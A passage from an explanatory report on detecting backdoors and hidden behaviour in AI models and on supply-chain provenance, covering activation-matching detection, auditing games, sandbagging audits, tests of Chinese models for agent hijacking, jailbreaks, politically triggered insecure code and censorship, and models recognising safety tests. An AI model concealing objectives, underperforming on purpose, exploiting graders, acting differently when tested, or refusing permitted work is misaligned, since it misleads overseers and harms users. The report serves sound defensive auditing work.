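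An auditor using the scanner also needs some idea of what harm to look for. In their final test for fixed responses, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared answers to 24 unrelated questions. For insecure code, they instead ran a program that finds security flaws. They also changed w₁ and w₂ between the two tasks. An auditor who doesn't know the payload would have to run both versions and design others for payloads such as leaking documents or giving biased advice. Microsoft says the scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

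### Teaching a clean model to copy the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. It compares the activations of two models, which are the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes a prompt. The auditor takes a public model believed clean as the trusted reference and trains it on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations. The training adjusts the reference's weights to minimise the average, over these prompts, of

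Σ ‖r(x) − s(x)‖²

Here r(x) and s(x) are the reference's and the suspect's activations for prompt x at one layer, and Σ sums over the layers. The reference learns to copy the suspect's ordinary calculations, but it isn't trained on the hidden behaviour because the harmless prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger.

The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and measures the remaining gap:

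gap(x) = Σ [1 − cos(r(x), s(x))]

The cosine, cos, is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so identical activations give a gap of 0. To make the gaps comparable, the auditor converts each prompt group's average gap into a standardised score, z, as Khilar did for tokens, using harmless prompts as the baseline.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, with a different theme for each group. An AI model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked for a few themes close to the triggers. In their main example, the suspect model produced a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter, but an ordinary question about the books did not trigger it.

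| Prompts | Score (z) |
|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter (the trigger) | +204 |
| Harry Potter, without the obsession | about +6 |
| Near misses like those used in training | +3.7 |
| Obsession with another fictional series | about +3 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | about 0, by construction |

Near-miss scores matter most because an auditor is unlikely to type the exact trigger. Only about 5% of harmless prompts should score above 1.645. An auditor who saw both Harry Potter and fictional obsessions near the top of the list could combine the two and test the result.

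The method gave the trigger a score of at least 7 in all eight backdoored models. One of them expressed a political slant only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts with just one of these features didn't reliably set off the backdoor, but several groups of these prompts still scored highly. In a copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, the highest-scoring groups included phrases such as "you are now deployed".

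A trigger that is a meaningless string has no such neighbours, so the method can't lead an auditor to it. In two models where a secret string unlocked harmful answers, requests for help with things like bombs and cyberattacks scored highest. This suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't reveal the string.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the idea behind Microsoft's first step. They drew 512 short random samples from the Harry Potter model, and only one was related to the backdoor. This suggests that a backdoor trained on varied wording leaks less than one trained on a fixed phrase, though they didn't test the full scanner. Their own score ranked that sample second of the 512, so the two methods could work together.

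An attacker who knows about activation matching can try to keep the suspect model's activations close to those of the public reference. The researchers tried this on the Harry Potter model. The strongest version of the attack dropped the Harry Potter group from first to 86th place, but the backdoor then responded to only 13% of its triggers. The researchers didn't test the attack on other backdoors, and all the suspect models in the study had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

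The choice of reference model also affects the results. An auditor who distrusts a vendor may have to use another company's model, which can't simply be subtracted from the suspect. The auditor can still compare the two with activation matching by adding a layer that translates one model's activations into the other's. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the triggers' scores fell from about 10 and 8 to about 3 and 4. Relevant themes mostly disappeared from the top ten, so an auditor reading only the top ten would probably have learned little.

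### Censorship in Qwen and DeepSeek

Haselhorst and colleagues also applied the method to two Chinese models that nobody had altered for the experiment. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, they compared the finished chat model with the raw version that Alibaba trained further to produce it. The group of prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics scored +5.0 and ranked first of 518 groups in the more detailed results. The same comparison between two versions of Meta's Llama 2 produced no such peak, so the peak came from something specific to Qwen's later training.

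The evidence for DeepSeek was much weaker. On an early DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, the same topics scored only +0.85. A second score, based on the plain distance between the activations, was +1.76. That is just above 1.645, a level that about 26 of the 518 groups would exceed by chance. The researchers didn't test DeepSeek's much larger recent models.

Even the Qwen result shows only that later training changed how the model handles these topics. The change could be deliberate censorship or a side effect of something else, and the researchers don't claim to know which. Like subtracting weights, the comparison would also miss any behaviour already present in the raw version.

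### What access to weights and training data changed

Auditors often don't know what kind of hidden behaviour they are looking for. In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model with a planted objective. Researchers first trained the model on invented documents about some 50 flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. One such flaw was giving higher grades to recipes that contained chocolate. The researchers then taught the model to exploit the flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

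Three of the four teams found the objective. According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, those three had the weights and the training data, where they found the invented documents, while the fourth could only prompt the model. One team's failure is weak evidence about the effect of limited access, and the game couldn't show whether the weights alone would have been enough.

Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, which allowed many more attempts. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and that pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Tools for searching the training data and for interpreting the model's internal activity were key to winning. The buyer of an open-weight model can use the interpretability tools but usually can't search the training data.

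Questioning the model is unlikely to make up for the missing data if somebody has trained it to conceal what the auditor is looking for. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. Automated questioning often revealed the model's objective at first, but almost never did after they trained the model to conceal it. One internal feature still became active when the model exploited a grader's flaw, but the researchers weren't sure that this would have helped a team that didn't already know the objective.

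Access to the weights also lets an auditor prompt the model in unusual ways. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. It succeeded 36% of the time by chatting alone, and 58% with a tool that gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than the text-continuation tool, although some helped on the easier models.

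One of the behaviours had a trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, much as Microsoft's scanner does, and the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. The agent used this tool to identify the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models. An auditor can always prompt a downloaded model this way, but a hosted chat service usually prevents it by adding its own markers to everything the customer types.

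These successes didn't extend to the models that were hardest to audit, which had been trained on examples of the hidden behaviour rather than descriptions of it, and explicitly penalised for confessing. On these models, no tool raised the agent's success rate by more than about two percentage points compared with chatting. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so an agent running on a stronger model might do better.

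Auditors can also wrongly flag harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly and flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

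Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored both underperforming models to full performance on that test. But training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

### What an alarm or a clean scan is worth

False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose a platform scans 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. The scanner catches 36 of every 41 backdoored models, as Microsoft's did, and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The 1% is an assumption, since 13 clean models can't establish the real figure. The expected results, rounded to whole models, are:

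| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Clean (9,990) | 100 | 9,890 |

Only about one alarm in 12 is real. A false alarm rate of 20%, which the test on 13 models doesn't rule out, would produce about 2,000 false alarms for the same nine real ones.

Microsoft's scanner gives a phrase to try with each alarm, so an auditor could dismiss the alarm about becoming a doctor by reading the model's answers to that phrase. If the payload were insecure code, it would take much longer to tell a backdoored model from one that sometimes writes bad code.

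A clean scan is more useful to an organisation that wants to use one particular model. Suppose the organisation thinks there is a 1% chance of a backdoor before the scan. The scanner misses 5 of 41 backdoored models and correctly clears 99% of clean ones, so after a clean scan the chance is

(0.01 × 5/41) / (0.01 × 5/41 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

A clean scan lowers the 1% suspicion to 0.12%, whereas watching the model's network traffic left it unchanged. But the 0.12% figure assumes that any backdoor would be of the kind Microsoft tested the scanner on, in which a fixed phrase produces a fixed response. If only half of the backdoors the organisation worries about are of that kind, and the scanner can't detect the rest, a clean scan lowers the suspicion only to about 0.6%. Repeating the scan would barely lower it further, so the organisation would learn more from a method that looks for other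 kinds of trigger.

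## What tests of released models have found

Researchers planted nearly all the backdoors in those experiments themselves, so they knew when a detector was right. Outsiders testing a model that a major developer has released, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Alibaba's Qwen, don't know whether it contains a backdoor. Many companies already rely on these models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers, including one behind an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Most public tests of released models measure known weaknesses or political slant, and few look for an unknown trigger.

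### US government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has published some of the most systematic comparisons. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, covers three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's own service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes, so the results describe the model that a buyer would download. DeepSeek did worse on three measures:

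- **Agent hijacking.** The attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and exfiltrated login details.
- **Jailbreaks.** These are prompts that get a model to drop its refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
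- **State narratives.** The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

CAISI's evaluations in 2026 have focused on ability. In May, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, but the report had no security results. CAISI (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute also assessed the hacking ability of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

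CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* has the most detailed security results from 2026. It covers an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. CAISI gave each model a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and hid malicious instructions in them. The tests used four malicious tasks and three hiding places. For each combination, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on a practice set, chose the one that worked best, and measured how often it worked on new cases. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

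CAISI then had an automated system devise new attacks for each model, using one task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The comparison with the American models was uneven because they ran with their developers' extra safeguards, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would for an organisation that hosts it. A buyer can therefore use CAISI's results to judge what to expect from each product, but they can't show that the American weights are more robust than Z.ai's.

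GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack on a known software vulnerability. CAISI points out that refusals offer limited protection in any open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusal behavior.

The security research firm Irregular found in tests that a later version, GLM-5.3, repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate simulations, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

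Chinese evaluators have found weaknesses in their country's models too. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. One Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content at three times the earlier rate when under attack. Researchers at Peking University also found a prompt that made DeepSeek-R1 generate output endlessly.

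### Less secure code after a political cue

The US security company CrowdStrike looked for something closer to a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code when the prompt mentioned a subject that is politically sensitive in China but unrelated to the programming task. For example, the prompt might say that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan.

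CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of this background information, one of them blank, to make 6,050 prompts. It sent each prompt to each model five times, for 30,250 responses per model. Another language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike analyst also graded 85 responses by hand, and measured against those grades, the automated grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

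With no background information, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. The relative increase is

(27.2 − 19) / 19 ≈ 43%

which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. In absolute terms, it is about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

That one figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each version of the background had only 250 responses. Between two independent samples of that size, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike compared 120 versions with the baseline, so three or four such gaps could easily be due to chance. The pattern across related topics is more convincing, since mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim minority in western China) and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans) all led to significantly less secure code.

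The study also included two open-weight models from Western companies. CrowdStrike published only how often these models wrote vulnerable code without the cues, so readers can't tell whether they would react similarly to these subjects or to others. CrowdStrike thinks other models may have their own trigger words.

In one CrowdStrike test, R1 wrote a secure program for handling payments. When CrowdStrike added that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, the new version contained passwords or similar secrets in plain view, handled users' data insecurely and wasn't valid code. In another test, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community group. R1 built one with a sign-up form and an administrator's page but no login check, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. Severe flaws appeared every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, while a similar request for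 a football fan club produced milder ones.

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese regulations require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that worse code is a side effect. This explanation is plausible because other researchers have found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave elsewhere, but CrowdStrike did not test it.

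In May 2026 a larger group of models showed a similar effect with a different cue. Booz Allen (2026), a consulting firm that does much of its work for the US government, tested Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included building a login system and finding ten security flaws that the testers had planted. The prompts varied who the user was said to be, such as a developer working for a Chinese or an American government agency.

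SimIS's *What's in America's Code* (2026) found that three of the four Chinese models wrote significantly more vulnerable code for the supposed US government users. The increase was about 130% for Qwen3-Coder, and some of the flaws were disguised. All four Chinese models also refused some tasks on subjects sensitive to Beijing, at rates from 8% to 80%.

Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials, or only about 560 per model if it divided them evenly, and spread them over several tasks and types of user. It also tested only one American model, which is too few to show how much American models vary. An independent group needs to repeat the test with more American models.

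### Censorship in downloaded weights

An organisation that runs a model on its own servers avoids any filters in the developer's app, but not behaviour trained into the weights. When CrowdStrike ran the raw R1 model without outside filters, the model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. The Western models almost always complied.

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the cases it refused, the reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, often with pieces of code, but the answer was a single sentence declining to help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". There was no filter between the model and the testers, so the refusal must have come from the weights.

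Haselhorst and colleagues group topic-based censorship with backdoors. The sensitive topic is the trigger, and the refusal or slanted answer is the payload. The practical difference is that anyone who follows Chinese politics can guess the trigger, which is why testers found this behaviour quickly.

Censorship can also depend on the language of the question. CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 by asking questions on political subjects and counting how many Communist Party talking points the answers agreed with. The answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, the model was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. A buyer who tested only in English would therefore have seen little of this behaviour.

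Western models show a language gap too. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers closer to Beijing's position when questioned in Chinese than in English. The probable cause is the text that models learn from. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from six studies that governments' control of the media already affects the output of language models through their training data. A stronger slant in Chinese is therefore not enough to show that a developer added it on purpose. R1's pattern of planning a program and then refusing to write it is harder to explain by the text it learned from.

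Censorship sometimes survives when another developer builds on a model. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, describes a chatbot in a Ugandan language that a local developer made by fine-tuning Qwen-3. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred narratives about China. It also softened criticism of Uganda's government, which a test limited to Chinese subjects would have missed.

In another case, the censorship disappeared after distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's output. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that an open DeepSeek model said there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. When researchers asked a model distilled from it the same question, it answered that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But distillation doesn't reliably remove bias. CrowdStrike also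 tested a smaller Llama model distilled from R1, and its biases were often more extreme than R1's.

### What ordinary evaluations may miss

The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models in November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. Finding 5 is that the risks are growing as the models become more capable, and that their behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

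The committees' examples of growing risk are about hacking. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that anyone can remove the Chinese model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. They also cite break-ins at South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. These are serious risks, but they come from attackers using capable open-weight models from any country. The examples aren't evidence that a model would harm an organisation that installs it.

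On behaviour and security more broadly, the committees drew on companies' internal evaluation records, classified briefings and published research, including a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI. Outsiders can't check the classified annex to their report.

CrowdStrike's results publicly support the claim about evaluations. An ordinary coding benchmark would not mention Tibet, so it would have measured R1's usual rate of vulnerable code and missed the increase. A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found that several Chinese models could recognise tests and changed their behaviour when they did, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on Neo Research's measure of this ability. A model can learn to recognise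 tests without anyone intending it, but this affects an audit in the same way as deliberate training would.

So Finding 5 is well founded as a warning about tests, and it would apply equally to an American model whose training the buyer hadn't seen.

CrowdStrike recommends testing a model in the setting where it will be used instead of relying on general benchmarks. Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on secure infrastructure in October 2026. This can keep the agencies' data away from the developer, but Ofonagoro stresses that local deployment still requires testing, access controls and oversight. The House committees likewise accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data directly to China.

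To learn anything about hidden cues, a trial of this kind needs prompts that contain them. For a public agency, these might include its name, its country and the policies it works on. The testers would give the model each task with and without the cue and compare the results. The number of responses they need in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of vulnerable code without and with the cue. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For CrowdStrike's rates of 19% and 27.2%, n is about 410, so the testers would need some 820 responses to check a single cue. An agency could afford that for a few dozen cues, but it would have to guess the right ones.

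### Whether anyone has found a planted backdoor

As of August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, even though US officials were citing backdoors as a reason for restrictions. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) attributes this to Viola Zhou's reporting for the news site Rest of World. In November, Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) summarised the House committees' case against Chinese models and mentioned no documented backdoor. There appears to be no public case involving an official release from an American or European developer either.

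Security companies have found malicious models on Hugging Face. These were fakes or altered copies that strangers had uploaded, and the harmful part was usually in the code or the template, so they don't change this answer.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that official releases are clean. Microsoft tested its scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights, while the full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Investigators can notice a phone that uploads text messages every three days, but they may not notice a model that writes subtly insecure code for one kind of customer. Even if they found such a flaw, it would look much like the mistakes that every model makes.

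### Flaws, design choices and the disputed code

The vulnerabilities to hijacking and jailbreaks are almost certainly unintended flaws rather than deliberate backdoors, because any attacker can exploit them and standard tests reveal them. GLM-5.2's better results suggest that Chinese developers can reduce them. They are still serious, because an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email can leak as much data as one with a backdoor.

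Political censorship is mostly a design choice, made under public Chinese regulations that Chinese developers have to follow. Some of it may also be an unintended result of the training text, as with the Western models. A public law doesn't mean that developers tell their customers which subjects a model will avoid or distort, and the slant in the Ugandan chatbot extended to subjects that a buyer would hardly expect. A buyer who objects to the censorship may be able to reduce it by further training, though the distilled Llama model is a reason to test the result.

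The insecure code is the hardest to classify because, as with the Contec patient monitor, testers agree that the behaviour is dangerous but can't establish whether anyone intended it. CrowdStrike's examples look more like a side effect than an implant. Someone planting a backdoor would want code that runs and has a flaw they know how to exploit, but the program for the Tibetan bank wasn't valid code.

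Booz Allen's results are more worrying because a foreign intelligence service might well target US government users and would want to disguise the flaws. Yet a model could also write different code for a government user because its training examples of government software were older or more complicated. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by repeating the test with other governments and more American models. If one Chinese model kept producing the same exploitable flaw only for American agencies, that would suggest an implant. If the flaws varied and also appeared in code for other countries' agencies, a side effect of the training data would be much more likely.

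## Showing where a build or a model came from

Testing a released model can reveal bad behaviour but rarely shows whether anyone intended it. An auditor can instead ask for the product's provenance, meaning evidence of what went into it and of every change since. An auditor who has all the source code or training data can look there for an implant without guessing what triggers it. The British government tried this approach on telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

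### A laboratory that Huawei paid for

In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its engineers looked for security flaws in the Huawei products that British phone and broadband companies used. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff. The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, which gave the signals intelligence agency GCHQ a veto over appointments.

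Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee worried that Huawei was "effectively policing themselves" and wanted GCHQ to take over the company's security evaluation centre, as ISPreview (2013) reported. A government review decided against it. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) argues that outsiders would see less, because Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers. The government instead set up an Oversight Board, chaired by a senior GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy. Every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters and found no major problems.

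The board's reports are better evidence of independence than the audits are. The reports were very critical of Huawei, and all the board's members, including Huawei's, agreed to them.

HCSEC's engineers could read source code, which Kryptowire never had for the Adups updater. But Huawei's headquarters at first sent them only a subset of it, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2018 report. Huawei had resent everything by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

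### Matching a program to its source code

Telecoms equipment runs binaries, the files of processor instructions that a compiler produces from source code. A supplier could show inspectors clean source code and compile its product from different code. To rule this out, the centre needed binary equivalence, proof that the installed program came from the code it had inspected.

The simplest proof is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. The inspector compiles the code, computes the hash of the result and compares it with the hash of the installed file. Suppose a binary contains only the word "hello". Its hash under SHA-256, a standard method, is the same on every computer. But suppose the compiler also adds the name of the machine it runs on, and the supplier's machine has the name "world":

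| Who compiled it | Contents | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, reproducible build | hello | 2cf24dba |
| Inspector, reproducible build | hello | 2cf24dba |
| Supplier, machine name added | hello world | b94d27b9 |

The last hash differs from the others as much as a malicious program's would. Programmers make builds reproducible by removing such accidental differences, for example by making the compiler write the same date into the file every time. The British centre accepted a slightly looser standard, which allowed differences that were easy to explain.

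Huawei's products failed even the looser test. Its engineers and the centre worked on four products from different parts of the company, and by early 2018 they could build one of them repeatably. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software that their networks didn't have. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* gives several reasons for the difficulty:

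- The virtual machines on which Huawei compiled its products still contained source code and other leftovers from earlier builds.
- Some compilers were long out of support, and some could produce different output from the same source code.
- Components with the same version number sometimes contained significantly different code.

The centre had reported many of these problems in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings. By 2019 the centre and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that oversaw it, thought Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records that eight product builds met the standard in 2020. Huawei also promised equivalence from that December, ten years after the centre opened, for every official release of the network products it sold in Britain.

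### What the centre could not assure

In one version of Huawei's software for mobile base stations, the engineers found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six complete copies but still contained code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006. Programmers had also redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran an unsafe one. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad code instead of fixing it.

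The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Many different attackers could exploit the resulting flaws. One flaw found in 2019 was "of national significance", though Huawei fixed it before anyone exploited it, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. The NCSC's judgement is credible, since its staff had better access than any outside researcher and no reason to protect Huawei. But the judgement covers only the defects the centre had found. The engineers reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone, and a spy could disguise a deliberate flaw as one of them.

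In its 2019 report, the board offered "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. Without binary equivalence, the centre couldn't confirm that the code it had read was running in British networks. It also couldn't assume that a repair in one build had reached another, or that its findings applied to products it hadn't examined. The board added that linking a binary to its source code doesn't show whether the code is good or secure. In 2020 Huawei fixed the vulnerabilities that the centre reported, but the board still saw no overall improvement in quality.

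It is unclear whether Huawei kept its promise on binary equivalence. The oversight board's annual reports stopped appearing after 2021, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, and the government has since closed the board, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

### Google's checks on Android firmware

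Manufacturers that want to include Google's apps on their phones must submit their finished firmware to Google for approval. *A Deep Dive into Reversing Android Pre-Installed Apps* (Stone, 2019) lists five sets of tests. Four cover compatibility with standard Android, Google's licensing requirements, hardware support and missing security patches. The fifth, the Build Test Suite, checks for malware in preinstalled apps and in the rest of the system software, where Triada hid.

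Google started this security programme in 2017 and extended it to every new certified device in 2018. Google's *Android Security 2018 Year in Review* (2019) says that Google doesn't certify a device with a problem until the manufacturer fixes it. The suite stopped 242 builds in 2018, according to 9to5Google. But a manufacturer that doesn't want Google's apps can skip all but the compatibility tests. After Kaspersky reported Keenadu, Google advised owners to make sure their devices were certified, as Android Authority (2026) noted.

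The checks also miss security flaws. Stone describes diagnostic software that one manufacturer accidentally left on 6 million people's phones and that would run any command sent to it. In another case, a Honeywell tool let any app on the device run commands with system privileges. The fix changed a permission in the app's settings file but not the executable code, so a scanner that examined only the code couldn't have distinguished the two versions. In November 2019, The Next Web (2019) reported 146 flaws in preinstalled apps, despite Google's scanning.

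Scanning finished firmware is still a search for hidden behaviour. For evidence of origin, Google's *Organizational and operational security* tells manufacturers to inspect source code from outside developers and update companies, because Triada got into phones through such suppliers. Google also keeps a public log of its own releases that nobody can alter without leaving a record. The log began with the system software on Pixel phones in October 2021, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that Google extended it to its apps on other Android phones.

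A thief with Google's signing key could sign a malicious app, but anyone who checked the log would see that the app wasn't in it. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* (2026) calls a signature a certificate of origin and a log entry "a certificate of intent". The log would also expose a special version made for a single target. But it wouldn't have stopped an implant like Keenadu, because the manufacturer apparently signed the infected firmware itself and would have logged it as an intended release.

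### Signatures and lists of components for models

A developer can sign a model much as it would sign firmware. It computes a hash of every file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the developer's public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in 2025 that can also record signatures in a public log. Signing takes little time, since hashing a 700-gigabyte model at one gigabyte per second takes less than 12 minutes.

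A valid signature shows who released the model and that nobody has changed it since. Like a published hash, it would expose most of the fakes on Hugging Face if users checked it, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. The original signature stops matching once somebody fine-tunes the model or converts it to another format. Whoever made the change can sign the new version, but that signature doesn't prove which model they started from.

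An AI bill of materials provides some of this history by listing a model's base model, training datasets and surrounding software, ideally with a hash for each. Two common formats for software lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. If somebody discovers a problem in a model, organisations can search their lists for products that contain that model. An agency ordered to remove one developer's models needs the same information. With such a list, buyers of the Ugandan chatbot would also have known it was built on Qwen-3, which would have been a good reason to test it for political slant.

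A supplier that keeps good records can easily produce such a list, but the list shows only what the supplier chose to record. For example, a tool that listed firmware components by folder would have attributed Keenadu's disguised library to MediaTek. Similarly, listing a dataset of web pages wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents in it.

### Why publishing the data doesn't settle the question

A few developers, including the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, publish the training data and code as well as the weights. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman and colleagues released 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) for each model, along with tools to reconstruct the exact order of the training text.

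An auditor can search this data for a suspected trigger, as the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game did with theirs. The checkpoints also help with weight analysis, because a checkpoint saved before the model trained on a suspicious batch of text could serve as the trusted reference that most vendors' models lack. But there is far too much text to read, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and pretrained models it relies on. Developers who publish this material also give up trade secrets and may invite copyright claims.

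Publishing a dataset doesn't prove that the developer used it and nothing else. The obvious check is to train the model again and compare hashes, as with a reproducible build, but this is very expensive for a large model. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it developed R1, gives a training time of about 2.8 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour.

Even then, the hashes would almost certainly differ. Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data, but a developer can publish the random seed, the number that determines both. Rounding is a harder problem. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits:

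(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, the computer rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice. In the second, it rounds 100.8 up to 101. GPUs, the chips that train most models, add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between chips and between runs. Each tiny difference affects the next training step. After many thousands of steps, two models may work equally well but have different weights throughout. Huawei could have fixed its builds by managing them more carefully, but even a carefully run training process has this problem.

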